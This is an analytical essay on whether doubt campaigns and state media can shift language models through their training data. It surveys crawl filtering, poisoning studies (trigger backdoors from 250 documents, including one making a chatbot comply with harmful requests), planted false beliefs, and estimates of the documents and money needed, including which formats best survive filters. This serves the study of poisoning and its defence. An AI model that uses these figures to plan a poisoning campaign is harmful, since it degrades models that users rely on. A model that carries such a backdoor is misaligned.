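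The filtering figures come from a single open pipeline. A commercial developer with a different crawler and filters could drop pages at a very different rate, and outsiders have no way to check.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of planted text. Claims that one brand or company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of 300 documents. Strings of random characters, meant to make a model produce nonsense, survived in 1.2 per cent of 257. Rewriting is therefore a weak defence against plausible sentences, which are what a doubt campaign produces.

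### Why advertisements failed

Advertising networks also let outsiders put text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. The slot was empty in 92.9 per cent of cases, because a script fills it when somebody opens the page and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts.

The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages with the scripts running. Most slots now filled, but 75.9 per cent of them held a frame, which is a separate page embedded in the first. Browsers keep a frame's contents apart from the main page's text. About 5.6 per cent contained ordinary text. The researchers inspected it and found only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it from an advertiser.

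This result applies only to advertisements that automated networks place. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers agree to run in the style of their own journalism. These can be part of a page's main text, so a crawler could collect them like any other article. They also resemble the newspaper statements and opinion columns of past doubt campaigns more closely than banner advertisements do.

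### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

In an audit published in April 2026, DFRLab looked for real propaganda instead of simulating it. By November 2025, Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network, up from 37 a year earlier. The network's English site publishes a list of its pages, which makes them easy for crawlers to find, but the site was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl archived them.

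The audit's evidence does not fully support DFRLab's claim that this material will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Each release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, and many developers filter them before training. But 40,000 pages could make up much of what a model learns about a narrow subject with little other coverage.

The evidence that web text ends up in a model comes from older material. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completed an RT article about Ukrainian laboratories almost word for word, was trained on data that ends in December 2023. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year, and DFRLab thinks this is probably why the model could reproduce it. But Meta removes duplicates before training, which should have eliminated many of those copies. Other websites that reprinted or quoted the article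 may also have contributed.

Doppelgänger left no trace in the model, although Common Crawl had archived its site. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, but nobody outside the company knows.

The explanation is clearer for Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Its sites load their articles with scripts, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the article text. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on scripts, and Common Crawl saved some of them. In one, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War, and the model completed the text almost word for word. The model also reproduced phone numbers and addresses from the firms' commercial announcements.

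A failed test doesn't prove that a text was missing from the training data. Models seldom memorise a passage that appears there only once, so this method mainly detects text that occurs many times. It would probably miss the influence of a hundred differently worded articles that all describe the same finding as uncertain. A doubt campaign's output looks more like those articles than like one article copied 17 times.

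### Which campaign text fits the filters best

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how two quality filters treat different kinds of page. One, FineWeb-Edu, scores pages for educational value. The other, from a project called DCLM, looks for text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of chatbot conversations, and the Dolma 3 filter follows its design. The researchers sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by format and used each filter to select about 30 billion tokens, or 15 per cent. Their figures imply roughly these survival rates:

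| Format | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing, including literature reviews | 54% | 27% |
| Essays, editorials and long features | 31% | 25% |
| News articles | 11% | 7% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8% | 22% |
| Organisations' press releases and blog posts | 11% | 3% |
| Spam and advertisements | 3% | 10% |

Both filters kept a larger share of academic writing than of the other formats here. Press releases and spam both fell below the 15 per cent average. Think-tank publications have no category of their own. A long essay from a think tank would probably be classed as an essay and kept relatively often, while a short announcement would probably be classed as a press release and dropped more often. The choice of filter can make a large difference. DCLM kept nearly three times as large a share of comments as FineWeb-Edu did.

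Subject matter also helps campaign pages get into training data, because campaigns about tobacco, chemicals or the climate write largely about science and health. Both filters increased the share of text on these subjects, and the Olmo team gave science more weight in its final mix because this improved test scores.

Journal papers can also enter a corpus as PDF files. The Olmo team sent its own crawler to academic sites and paper repositories, where it collected 238 million distinct PDFs. Checks for language, spam, duplicates, personal information and formatting problems left 108 million, or 45 per cent. The files the team trained on supplied 13.6 per cent of the tokens in the final mix. The crawler did not bypass paywalls, so a freely available review could enter the corpus while the paywalled study it disputes stayed out.

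Journal-style reviews are therefore the campaign text most likely to survive filtering, followed by think-tank essays. A classifier that compares wording cannot distinguish a ghostwritten review from any other review.

This ranking is based only on format. None of these studies followed known campaign documents through a pipeline, although the 615,000 that Brulle and colleagues downloaded from climate groups' websites would be well suited to such a test. Volume can also make up for a low survival rate. If a spam network published a million distinct pages and a quality filter kept 3 per cent of them, 30,000 would get through, far more than the number of reviews any campaign could plausibly place in journals.

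## How much text it takes to change a model's answer

Text that gets into a training corpus may not change a model's answers. Estimates of how much poisoned text it takes to do so range from 250 documents to more than half of the model's training text on a subject. The estimates vary so widely partly because researchers had different goals. Some trained a model to respond to a secret phrase, some made it favour one brand over another, and some tried to change an answer that many unpoisoned documents support.

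### A backdoor from 250 documents

The lowest figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025. Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), on training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

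Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the connection would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

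The 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest one. The share fell more than twentyfold while the result stayed the same. If a fixed number of documents is enough, larger corpora make the attack easier, because they offer more places to put them. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models fairly safe because hardly anyone could supply enough text.

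The pattern held for other backdoors. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples determined how reliably a trigger made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones they needed.

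The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also left open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as casting doubt on a scientific finding, would need more documents than producing gibberish.

### Why a trigger has no competition

A model in pretraining learns to match the frequencies in its corpus. Suppose that F documents answer some question in a campaign's way and H documents answer it honestly. In the simplest picture, the model's probability of giving the campaign's answer approaches

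F / (F + H)

The trigger in a backdoor experiment is a string that appears nowhere else in the corpus, so H is zero and the fraction is 1 whether the corpus holds a billion tokens or ten trillion. The attacker only needs enough documents for the model to learn the pattern.

Training data contains a very large number of honest documents on a question such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, and that number grows whenever the developer collects more text. If there were 250 campaign documents and 250,000 honest ones, the campaign's share would be about 0.1 per cent.

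Real models do not follow the formula exactly. They generalise across differently worded documents, they can learn that press releases and textbooks make different claims, and post-training changes their answers again. But the formula explains why the figure of 250 cannot simply be applied to contested science. It also suggests that the right measure may be the documents' share of the text on that topic, rather than their number or their share of the whole corpus.

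### Tilting a preference between brands

Preferences between similar products fall between these cases. The web contains plenty of text about Citroën and Renault, but little of it settles which is better, so planted text competes only with weak, conflicting claims.

In their 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned. The text meant to manipulate the models' beliefs covered 50 product comparisons, including HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons. If they divided the text evenly, each comparison had about a million tokens. On questions held back from training, the finished chatbots still tended to favour the planted side.

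The paper is also the source of the widely repeated figure of 0.001 per cent of training data, but that figure applies only to a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues never tested belief manipulation with less than 0.1 per cent.

Graf and colleagues tried smaller amounts of planted text. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3, with planted text making up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. The planted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing.

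Without poison, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 52.5 per cent for the favoured company, close to chance. The three amounts of poison raised the score to 63.7, 71.2 and 71.5 per cent, gains of 11 to 19 percentage points. The researchers then applied instruction tuning, a form of post-training on sample requests and replies, using unpoisoned data. After that, the poisoned models scored only 2.3 to 3.3 points higher than a clean model with the same tuning. These gains no longer rose steadily with the amount of poison, and they may be mostly noise because there were so few test questions.

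These results came from planted text laid out like a conversation between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tested the same kind of content without the user and assistant labels, which made it closer to ordinary prose. This version moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points before tuning but had no real effect afterwards (−0.3 points). A doubt campaign's papers and essays are more like this version than like chatbot transcripts.

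The same experiment gives some evidence on whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the training data matters. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens is about 40 times the parameter count times the poisoned share. In the table, each small model is followed by a larger one that trained on roughly as many poisoned tokens, at a tenth of the share.

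| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift before tuning (points) | Shift after tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
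| 150 million | 0.1% | 6.0 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |

Before tuning, three of the four pairs show nearly equal shifts despite the tenfold difference in share. The effect levels off at about 20 points once a model has trained on a few million poisoned tokens. So for brand preferences, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift better than their share of the corpus. The comparison is imperfect because the models also differ in size, and larger models may learn more from each example. After tuning, the larger model in every pair kept less of the effect.

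### Medical misinformation at 0.001 per cent

Vaccines are closer to the subjects of doubt campaigns, and accurate text about them is abundant. In January 2025 Daniel Alber, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and their colleagues at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, published a study in *Nature Medicine* on poisoning models with false medical text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours and planted some of them in The Pile, a public training corpus that includes medical literature. In one test they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 per cent.

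TechSpot reports that, at the same share, more than 7 per cent of a poisoned model's answers contained incorrect information. The poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

Misleading text can measurably change a model's answers even when it makes up a very small share of the training data and honest text is plentiful. The measured effect was small, a few more bad answers in every hundred. That is far from a model that generally doubts vaccines, but it would still be serious for a medical chatbot with millions of users.

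Alber and colleagues also estimated that attacking Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 20 times the 2,000 articles in their own test, for a corpus 20 times as large, so the estimate assumes that the effect depends on the articles' share of the training data. If it depends on the number of articles instead, 2,000 would have been enough for Llama 2 as well.

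### When true and false text compete

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of four finished Qwen2.5 models, with between 500 million and 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 items of general knowledge. They controlled how much of this text gave the right answer (the cheetah is the fastest animal) and how much gave a plausible wrong one (the tiger). The text imitated several styles, including news, encyclopaedias, forums and academic prose. All of it was about these items, so the percentage of wrong, or "poisoned", text is a share of the text on the topic, not of a whole corpus.

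When 10 per cent of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. The rate was 27 to 33 per cent when half the text was false, and over 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent was. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100 per cent, but its detailed results show a lower rate at 50 per cent. Between a quarter and a third of answers matched neither the true answer nor the false one. Excluding those, the false answer made up roughly 10 per cent of answers when 10 per cent of the text was false and a little over 40 per cent when half was, which is close to the false share of the text, F / (F + H).

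The models had already learned the right answers in pretraining, but this gave them limited protection. When they were trained further on only false text, their preferences visibly shifted after about 100,000 tokens. A developer who updates a model with a batch of recent pages may therefore give those pages more influence than their share of all the model's training text would suggest. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of false statements from that of their share of the text, because the total amount of text was fixed and adding false statements meant removing true ones.

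As the false text increased, the models switched from right answers to wrong ones without becoming less certain. The proportion of answers that matched neither option barely changed. These results don't show whether poisoning can produce doubt, because Churina and colleagues planted flat assertions of a wrong answer. A doubt campaign claims that the evidence is incomplete, and a model trained on its text could learn to repeat that claim. None of the poisoning experiments described here used such text.

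*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examined what kind of false text competes best by training very small models on equal amounts of correct and incorrect material. When all the errors followed one consistent rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the correct version in 47.0 per cent of pairs, so it had no preference for the truth. The figure rose to 79.1 per cent when the errors followed two different rules, and to 83.1 per cent with three.

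Splitting the errors among three false rules instead of one made each false rule weaker, but it did not raise the correct version's share of the total probability, which was 47.9 per cent against one false rule and 41.8 per cent against three. This matters for campaigns like the tobacco industry's, which promoted several rival causes of lung cancer, because a campaign that only aims to make a question look open does not need any single alternative to win. It is unknown whether the result carries over from tiny models and artificial rules to scientific prose.

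### How firmly a model holds a planted belief

A model may repeat a false statement when asked about it directly but not use it anywhere else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by planting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and checking whether the model used them in related tasks and defended them when challenged. Another model wrote documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false fact as true. For each fact, the researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

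Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that cakes are normally baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and it then used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven. They also warned their models that their recent training had included something false and told them to rely on common sense. Most of the planted beliefs survived this warning, and most also survived a four-turn argument with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Claims that conflict with basic science held up less well. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

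The planted facts usually changed the model's answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. A campaign that publishes on the web would probably need more, because the researchers trained a model that had already been through post-training, so no later stage could weaken the effect. Half of the training text also supported the false fact, and they added nothing to contradict it.

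Three of their side experiments matter for doubt campaigns:

- The more probable a false statement seemed to the model beforehand, the better the planting worked. A claim that the evidence is incomplete sounds plausible for almost any finding, so it should be among the easier ones to plant.
- The apparent authority of the documents made no clear difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to cite real institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the beliefs took hold equally well. A respected name could still help a text get past editors and filters.
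- Varied documents led the model to apply the fact more widely than paraphrases of a single text did, although both worked about equally well when the question was direct.

Planting a fact in the prompt takes less effort than training a model on it, but the resulting belief is less durable. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared models trained to accept facts supplied in the prompt with models trained on 10,000 synthetic documents per fact. The beliefs supplied in the prompt gave way more easily when someone argued against them.

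In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on false statements repeated without variety, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct tests. Repetition changed their answers even on a fact as well supported as the capital of France, at least when the added text contained no true statements to oppose the false ones.

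Tian and Rizoiu then had the models play a game. A simple program had to choose a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions about groups of four cities. If the models had fully absorbed the false facts, the program would nearly always have picked the false capital. It did so in 2.7 to 21.3 per cent of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than with models trained on true statements. A test made up only of direct questions would have greatly overstated the change.

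Direct questions can also fail to reveal damage. In some runs with fewer false statements, models that still preferred the right capital when asked directly steered the program towards the wrong one. In another test, the researchers corrected the poisoned models by training them on the true statements. Where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons, but the program chose correctly in only 10.8 per cent of games, against 88.4 per cent for clean models given the same extra training. Where the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, the program chose correctly in 82.7 per cent of games after correction. The second case applies to a doubt campaign, which can add text to the record but rarely remove any.

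### The wording can mislead when the number is right

Tian and Rizoiu also worked with real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences of all kinds, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

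The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76 per cent of a short training run of 256,000 tokens. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Fifteen of its 36 answers included a claim of arson arrests, with the count ranging from 2 to 8 out of 12 across three runs. The claim appeared in 1 of 36 answers after training on neutral text and in 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so a fact-checker searching for that number would have missed the other eight.

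Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts caused the false claims. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but spoke of "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3 per cent of responses. With the number 183 and the same wording, the rate was 66.7 per cent. Passages that described the legal charges accurately produced no such claims, whichever number they contained.

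Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the methods of a doubt campaign. A paper can report every figure correctly and still describe a cause as an "association", and the bushfire result suggests that a model could learn that description along with the figures. That training run contained almost no text competing with the planted passages, so the result is weak evidence of how the same wording would affect a model's answers on a subject like smoking.

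### A number, a share of the corpus or a share of the topic

The difference between these measures is easiest to see in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, about the minimum size Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5.

If success depends on the share of the corpus and the threshold is 0.001 per cent, a campaign needs 100 million tokens:

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100,000,000

That is 100,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. If success instead depends on a fixed number of articles, as with backdoors, a few hundred may be enough. The implanted-fact experiments suggest it would take more, equivalent to 1,000 to 5,000 articles of this length.

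If a campaign's effect depends on its share of the documents on a topic, the number it needs depends on how many honest documents exist. Suppose it wants to supply a tenth of all the documents on a subject, the level at which Churina and colleagues found false answers 5 to 9 per cent of the time. To use invented counts, it would need 100,000 documents on a subject with 900,000 honest ones, but only 10 on an industrial chemical with 90, although so few might not affect a model at all. A campaign may realistically need both enough documents for the model to learn the claim and enough relative to the honest ones to compete with them.

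The evidence fits that combination better than it fits a fixed share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of unrelated text and found that it hardly mattered. The brand experiments gave a similar result before tuning. Honest text on the same question did matter when Churina and colleagues varied it.

The effect of diluting poisoned data depends on what researchers measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's general ability to predict clean text worsens as the poisoned share of its training data grows, roughly following a power law. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples to poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen the poison's effect. That study measured misaligned behaviour, not factual answers, but it is a reason not to assume that dilution always helps.

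A developer who doubles a corpus by crawling more of the web will usually collect about twice as much honest text on smoking too. A campaign would then have to double its output to have the same effect, just as it would if its share of the corpus were what mattered. The two rules give different results when the new text is about other subjects. For example, a trillion extra tokens of computer code would do nothing to protect an answer about pesticides.

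### What the text would cost

Writing this much text used to be expensive. A Philip Morris memo requested $6,000 for a report of 25 to 50 pages, or a few hundred thousand dollars per million tokens. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 using a language model to generate 40,000 documents totalling 20 million tokens, or $4 per million. The table applies both rates, to the nearest order of magnitude and without adjusting for inflation.

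| What success depends on | Articles of 1,000 tokens | Cost at the memo's rate | Cost with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number, as for a backdoor | A few hundred | $100,000 | A few dollars |
| A fixed number, as for an implanted fact | A few thousand | $1 million | Tens of dollars |
| 0.001 per cent of 10 trillion tokens | 100,000 | Tens of millions of dollars | Hundreds of dollars |

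The tobacco industry spent tens of millions of dollars a year on research and publicity, and American climate groups spent about as much on their climate work. Even at the memo's rate, either could have paid for the 100,000 articles with a year or two of spending. With a language model, the writing is now cheap enough for anyone to afford.

These calculations leave out the difficulty of getting the text into a training corpus, which is the harder part. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated for public comments, a campaign would have to submit about 190,000 comments to get 250 into the corpus. Journal papers probably survive filtering far more often, but a campaign couldn't publish 100,000 of them unnoticed. Its money would have the most effect in a data void, a topic on which there is little other text.

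### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could tell the three explanations apart by independently varying the number of campaign documents, the number of honest documents and the amount of unrelated text. None of the experiments above does this.

Researchers could test how much text it takes to change a model's answer by training it on papers about invented chemicals, because no outside text about them exists. One model could learn about several hundred of them at once. The corpus might contain 100 campaign papers on each chemical, with no honest studies of some, 100 of others and 10,000 of the rest. The researchers would then repeat the training with ten and a hundred times as much unrelated text.

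If only the number of campaign papers matters, the same number should distort the model's answers equally, regardless of how much other text is in the corpus. If their share of the corpus matters, adding unrelated text should reduce the distortion. If their share of the text on the topic matters, adding unrelated text should make no difference, but adding honest studies of the topic should reduce the distortion.

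An experiment on doubt campaigns would need to plant papers that hedge and raise objections, whereas earlier experiments planted text that asserted falsehoods. It would also need to test for false balance after post-training, because post-training removed most of the effect in the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained.

A university could afford to run a small version of the test, since each of Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter models took about nine hours to train on four servers. Only the large developers can run it at the size of a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues have suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in their large training runs to see which ones survive, and developers could add a few invented chemicals to the same corpus.

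## State-controlled media as evidence that coordinated publishing shifts models

In the poisoning experiments, researchers chose the false text and trained the models themselves. The best evidence that coordinated publishing has already changed commercial chatbots' answers comes from studies of governments, not companies. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May, combines five studies of China with a comparison of 37 other countries. The team focused on China partly because they could trace its government's wording through the scripts that central authorities, including the Communist Party's Publicity Department, send newspapers to print.

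### Government wording in a training corpus

Waight and colleagues began with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Two research assistants checked a sample of the weakest matches. One attributed 86 per cent of them to copying, and the other 95 per cent.

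More than 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. The share was between 3 and 24 per cent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, but close to the average for football and the weather. If a campaign's influence depends on its share of the text on a topic, the shares for individual topics matter more than the overall figure.

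The paper also reports that the matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is uneven, because the researchers counted state material by its wording and Wikipedia by its web address. When they counted Wikipedia by its wording too, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading novels. Most of the documents shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it whole. In *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the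 general information environment.

A developer who blocked every site on the researchers' list would therefore remove only about an eighth of the matching text, though the list probably misses some official sites. The matching wording also remained in CulturaX after its makers had cleaned the corpus and removed duplicates. But the matches do not show who wrote a passage first, or whether any commercial model trained on it.

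### Phrases that chatbots can finish

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state media, gave five commercial models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the model's ending nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases common on the rest of the Chinese web. The openings of the state phrases had more possible endings, so these phrases were not simply easier to guess.

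This makes it likely that the models' training data included state wording. It doesn't show how much, because the researchers chose phrases that occur often. A model can also learn a slogan from a foreign newspaper that quotes it, and a model that can finish a slogan won't necessarily support it in its answers.

### Training a model on government scripts

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers with similar topics and dates, and a third on Chinese web pages without the state wording. Each version then received the same post-training, mostly in English. GPT-4o judged their answers against those of a model that received only the post-training.

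After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer about China almost 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese. An unchanged model would have done so 50 per cent of the time. The articles contained at most 3.3 million tokens, which is within the range at which Slocum and colleagues successfully implanted facts.

Training on any of the three collections made the model's answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy. A version trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still answered that China is autocratic.

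The 80 per cent figure shows how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. An anonymous reviewer for *Nature* objected that a small model trained on almost nothing but propaganda was bound to repeat it, whereas commercial models are trained on a mixture that includes neutral and critical text. Waight and colleagues replied that state wording makes up a large share of Chinese text on sensitive subjects, and that two of their three collections contained no scripted news. But they accepted that the experiment is only suggestive. They also added the text late in the model's training, when new text tends to have more influence, and the effect weakened when they did the post-training in Chinese.

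### The same question in two languages

In the Llama experiment, scripted news changed answers most when the question was in Chinese. If a commercial chatbot had learned from state media, it should therefore be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language the prompt had been in. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

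The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more systems. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the researchers have since repeated the test with newer ones. They found the same pattern with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

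Other researchers had already reported that chatbots answer political questions differently in different languages, but state media may not be the cause. People writing in Chinese may think better of China regardless of what the state publishes, or developers may have put more effort into post-training in English.

### Thirty-seven other countries

If state control of the media is the cause, the same difference should appear wherever a government controls the press and most speakers of the language live in that country. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language. They asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in that language and in English, with about 134 prompts per country.

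The models tended to be more favourable to a country in its own language than in English if its press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, their answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the national language. The researchers generally found no such pattern when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the less free countries' languages do not simply produce more favourable answers about every country. The results were similar with other measures of media freedom, but weaker for questions about named leaders, which the Claude models tended to avoid.

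This is still a correlation across 37 countries. Countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways, such as how much their citizens write online or what they honestly think of their governments.

### From correlation to mechanism

Waight and colleagues argue that state media control explains all of these findings better than any rival explanation. In the Llama experiment, ordinary Chinese web pages did make the model more favourable to China, which fits the possibility that Chinese speakers simply write more favourably about the country. But scripted news shifted the model further, even compared with other state-controlled news on similar subjects. Weaker post-training in Chinese might explain the difference between Chinese and English answers, but it would not by itself explain why answers about other countries vary with press freedom.

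The argument that state media has some influence on commercial models is convincing. The size of that influence is unknown, because outsiders can't compare these models with otherwise identical ones trained without the state's text.

The researchers believe the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The scripted articles appeared between 2012 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, which supports their view. Margaret Roberts, another of the researchers, told Rediff (2026) that the findings are not evidence that governments control their media "with chatbots in mind". In this respect the scripts are more like the tobacco industry's old pamphlets than the Pravda network's pages. Waight and colleagues worry that governments will now try to influence models deliberately.

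### What a state can do that a company cannot

Waight and colleagues say their argument applies to any large institution, including companies and interest groups. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot of a particular kind of content, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country.

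A doubt campaign can be consistent, as the cigarette companies were for decades. But consistency can make a campaign easier to trace, because repeated wording allowed Waight and colleagues to trace the government's text. It may also be unnecessary, since Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents led a model to apply a planted fact more widely.

A company would find it harder to match a state's volume of publishing on a subject as well covered as smoking. The Chinese government publishes a great deal about its leaders and also prevents other people in China from criticising them. Waight, Yang and colleagues point out in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that when a country bans critical reporting, the training data in its language may also contain less criticism.

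Censorship can be more effective than publishing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 documents on a question support a campaign and 900 contradict it, so that the campaign supplies 10 per cent of the text. Doubling its output would raise that to 18 per cent:

200 / (200 + 900) ≈ 0.18

A censor who removed 800 of the opposing documents would raise it to 50 per cent without writing anything:

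100 / (100 + 100) = 0.50

To reach 50 per cent by publishing alone, the campaign would need 900 documents, nine times as many as it started with. Removing true text may also make the damage harder to repair, as it did in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments. Waight and colleagues' studies do not separate the effects of censorship and publishing, so we cannot tell how much of China's influence a company could reproduce by publishing alone.

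Companies have only partial substitutes for censorship. They can suppress their own research and sue or discredit scientists, but they cannot remove published studies from the world's libraries. Paywalls help them somewhat by keeping some independent studies out of training data. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned news outlets have a similar advantage, because they are often free to read while independent newspapers charge or try to block AI companies.

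A government can also regulate AI developers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o did on 99 per cent of the researchers' prompts. A cigarette or pesticide company has no comparable power over developers.

### Answers in small languages

A company could more easily supply much of the available text in a language with few speakers. A test by Waight and colleagues gives some idea of what would happen on a scientific subject. They collected childhood vaccination schedules from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive a particular dose.

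The models most often gave the American schedule, whatever the language of the prompt. Even for doses that a country schedules differently from the United States, they gave the American age 51 to 69 per cent of the time. They gave a country's own schedule more often if its language was spoken mostly in that country. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would give the local age 8 per cent of the time where 60 per cent of a language's speakers live in the country, and about 17 per cent where 98 per cent do. The prompts did not name the country, so an American answer was not necessarily a mistake. But the result suggests that dominating a language helps a publisher only modestly when the American or English-language record on the subject is large.

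A campaign in Icelandic to cast doubt on the harms of smoking would probably have little effect, because the models would still draw on what they had learned in English. For the same reason, a campaign that distorted the English-language record could affect answers in many other languages. Small languages look most exposed on local questions that English-speaking scientists have hardly studied, such as pollution from one country's smelters.

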